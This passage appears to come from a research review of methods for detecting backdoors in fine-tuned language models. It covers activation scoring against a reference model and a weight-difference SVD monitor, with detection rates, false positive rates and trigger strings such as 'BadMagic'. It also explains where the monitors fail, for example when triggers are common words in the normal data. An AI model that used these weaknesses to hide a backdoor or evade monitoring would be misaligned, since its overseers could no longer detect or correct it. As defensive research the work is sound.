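The second and third rows are encouraging because their triggers depend on meaning rather than fixed wording, like the biography trigger that Mahalanobis distance failed to detect on Gemma. The Chinese models are the only ones in the table without a planted backdoor, and their scores are among the lowest. Haselhorst and colleagues don't claim that anyone installed censorship deliberately, because ordinary further training of the base model could also explain the difference.

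The high scores for near misses are useful to someone auditing a model before release. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday and sensitive subjects, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written without knowing about the backdoors. For the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above average, although such questions do not set off the backdoor. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would learn where to look. In a monitor, though, the same scores would be false alarms. The paper gives no detection rate at a stated false positive rate, so its results cannot be compared with an AUROC or used to choose a threshold.

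The researchers compared the method's rankings only with random orderings, and did not run Mahalanobis distance or an autoencoder on the same prompts. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 across the eight models with backdoors, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which groups were relevant to each backdoor. Most results come from a single run, and no independent researchers appear to have repeated them.

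A suitable reference may be hard to find. The researchers trained the suspect models with planted backdoors from a Qwen model, and used that same model as the reference. When they used Llama 3.1 8B instead for two of these suspects, the scores for triggering prompts fell from 7.7 and 10.4 to 4.0 and 3.0. Part of the drop may have come from matching only one layer, which they did because the two models' vectors differ in length. The reference must also lack the behaviour being tested for. If both models censor the same topics, their activations may be similar and the score will stay low.

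A user with the original model could skip the matching step and subtract that model's activations from the suspect's. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tried this on five Llama-2 models whose backdoors make them comply with harmful requests. At a false positive rate of about 2%, the size of the difference caught 97% and 96% of triggering prompts on two models, but only 12%, 52% and 20% on the others. On those three, it also flagged around 70% of harmful requests that had no trigger. The models' safety training had changed their activations on harmful requests too, sometimes by more than the backdoor did.

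Two of the three are also among the 12 suspects in the Bonn tests. After matching, their triggering prompts scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above average, while near misses scored 8 and 6. This suggests matching helps a lot, though the two groups used different reference models and prompts.

### Watching the directions that fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan had a different remedy, which is to look at where the weights changed. Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from $W_{\text{base}}$ to $W_{\text{post}}$. A *singular value decomposition* splits the change into parts:

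$$W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in the matrix's output, and $\sigma_i$ is how strongly fine-tuning changed the output along it. Zhong and Raghunathan do this for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and keep the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each matrix. They leave out the last three layers, which gives 1,160 directions to monitor in a 32-layer model.

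The monitor then runs on normal conversations and records, for each direction, the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's activation. Afterwards it flags a conversation if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range. Unlike the trusted activations, the weight change shows which directions a backdoor is likely to use. Checking each direction separately keeps variation along one from hiding a shift along another.

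These are some of the results on models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The monitor read both the prompt and the answer.

| Fine-tuning method | Trigger | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI" | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| All weights (15 models) | "BadMagic" | 100% | 0.56% |
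| All weights (15 models) | "BadMagic" or "DeadSecret" | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback (5 models) | A different string for each | 99.8% | 0.70% |

LoRA fine-tuning restricts each weight change to a few directions, which makes those directions easy to find. The models trained without this restriction are therefore the better test, and the monitor still caught at least 93% of triggers on them.

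These false positive rates are far lower than the 12 to 16% for layerwise convergence fingerprinting, which Min and colleagues tested on some of the same trigger phrases but with different harmful behaviours. If one prompt in 10,000 had a trigger, and a monitor had a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0.42%, about one alarm in 43 would be real. Subtracting the base weights seems to matter a great deal. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, the monitor caught all the triggers on two of the five models with poisoned feedback. On the other three it caught 7%, 45% and 43%, with a false positive rate of about 10%.

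The 66.7% in the third row contradicts the paper's summary, which gives 93 to 100%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the normal conversations they used. Those conversations had already widened the monitor's ranges to include the backdoor's effect. Other trigger words gave a much better result. The monitor also widens a range whenever it flags something, so the user has to act on the first alarm because the monitor may not flag the same trigger again.

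Keeping false alarms this low takes a lot of normal data. With $t$ directions and $n$ normal conversations, the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$, because a new conversation has at most a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low in any given direction. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this upper bound is about 5%. The measured rates were lower, probably because an odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once. The 200 prompts that Min and colleagues used would be far too few.

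Nearly all these triggers are fixed strings. The closest test to one with a trigger based on meaning used three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or biological weapons. The monitor flagged 91%, 95% and 36% of questions about the forgotten subjects, with false positive rates below 2%. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that most activation-based methods need examples of the backdoor, but they did not compare the monitor with Mahalanobis distance or an autoencoder, neither of which needs such examples.

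Later work borrows from the method but does not repeat its main test. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same directions to work out what a model learned, but leaves the monitor out of its comparison because the monitor scores inputs, not models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites the monitor's results along with the limitation that it can find only behaviours present in the normal data. In the original paper, that limitation applies to auditing, where someone reads the most extreme conversations to see what a model has learned. For live monitoring, by contrast, having triggers in the normal data is a drawback, as the "2024" example shows.

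*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning also leaves anomalies in the weights, so a large weight change is not in itself evidence of a backdoor. The monitor might therefore flag someone who makes unusual use of a skill the developer added on purpose.

Researchers could compare all three methods with Mahalanobis distance, since each group has published its code. The Gemma model with the biography trigger would be a good first test because its original weights are public and could serve as both the clean reference and the base for the weight differences. If every method had the same normal prompts and a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rates would show which kind of extra information helps most with a trigger that activation scores miss.
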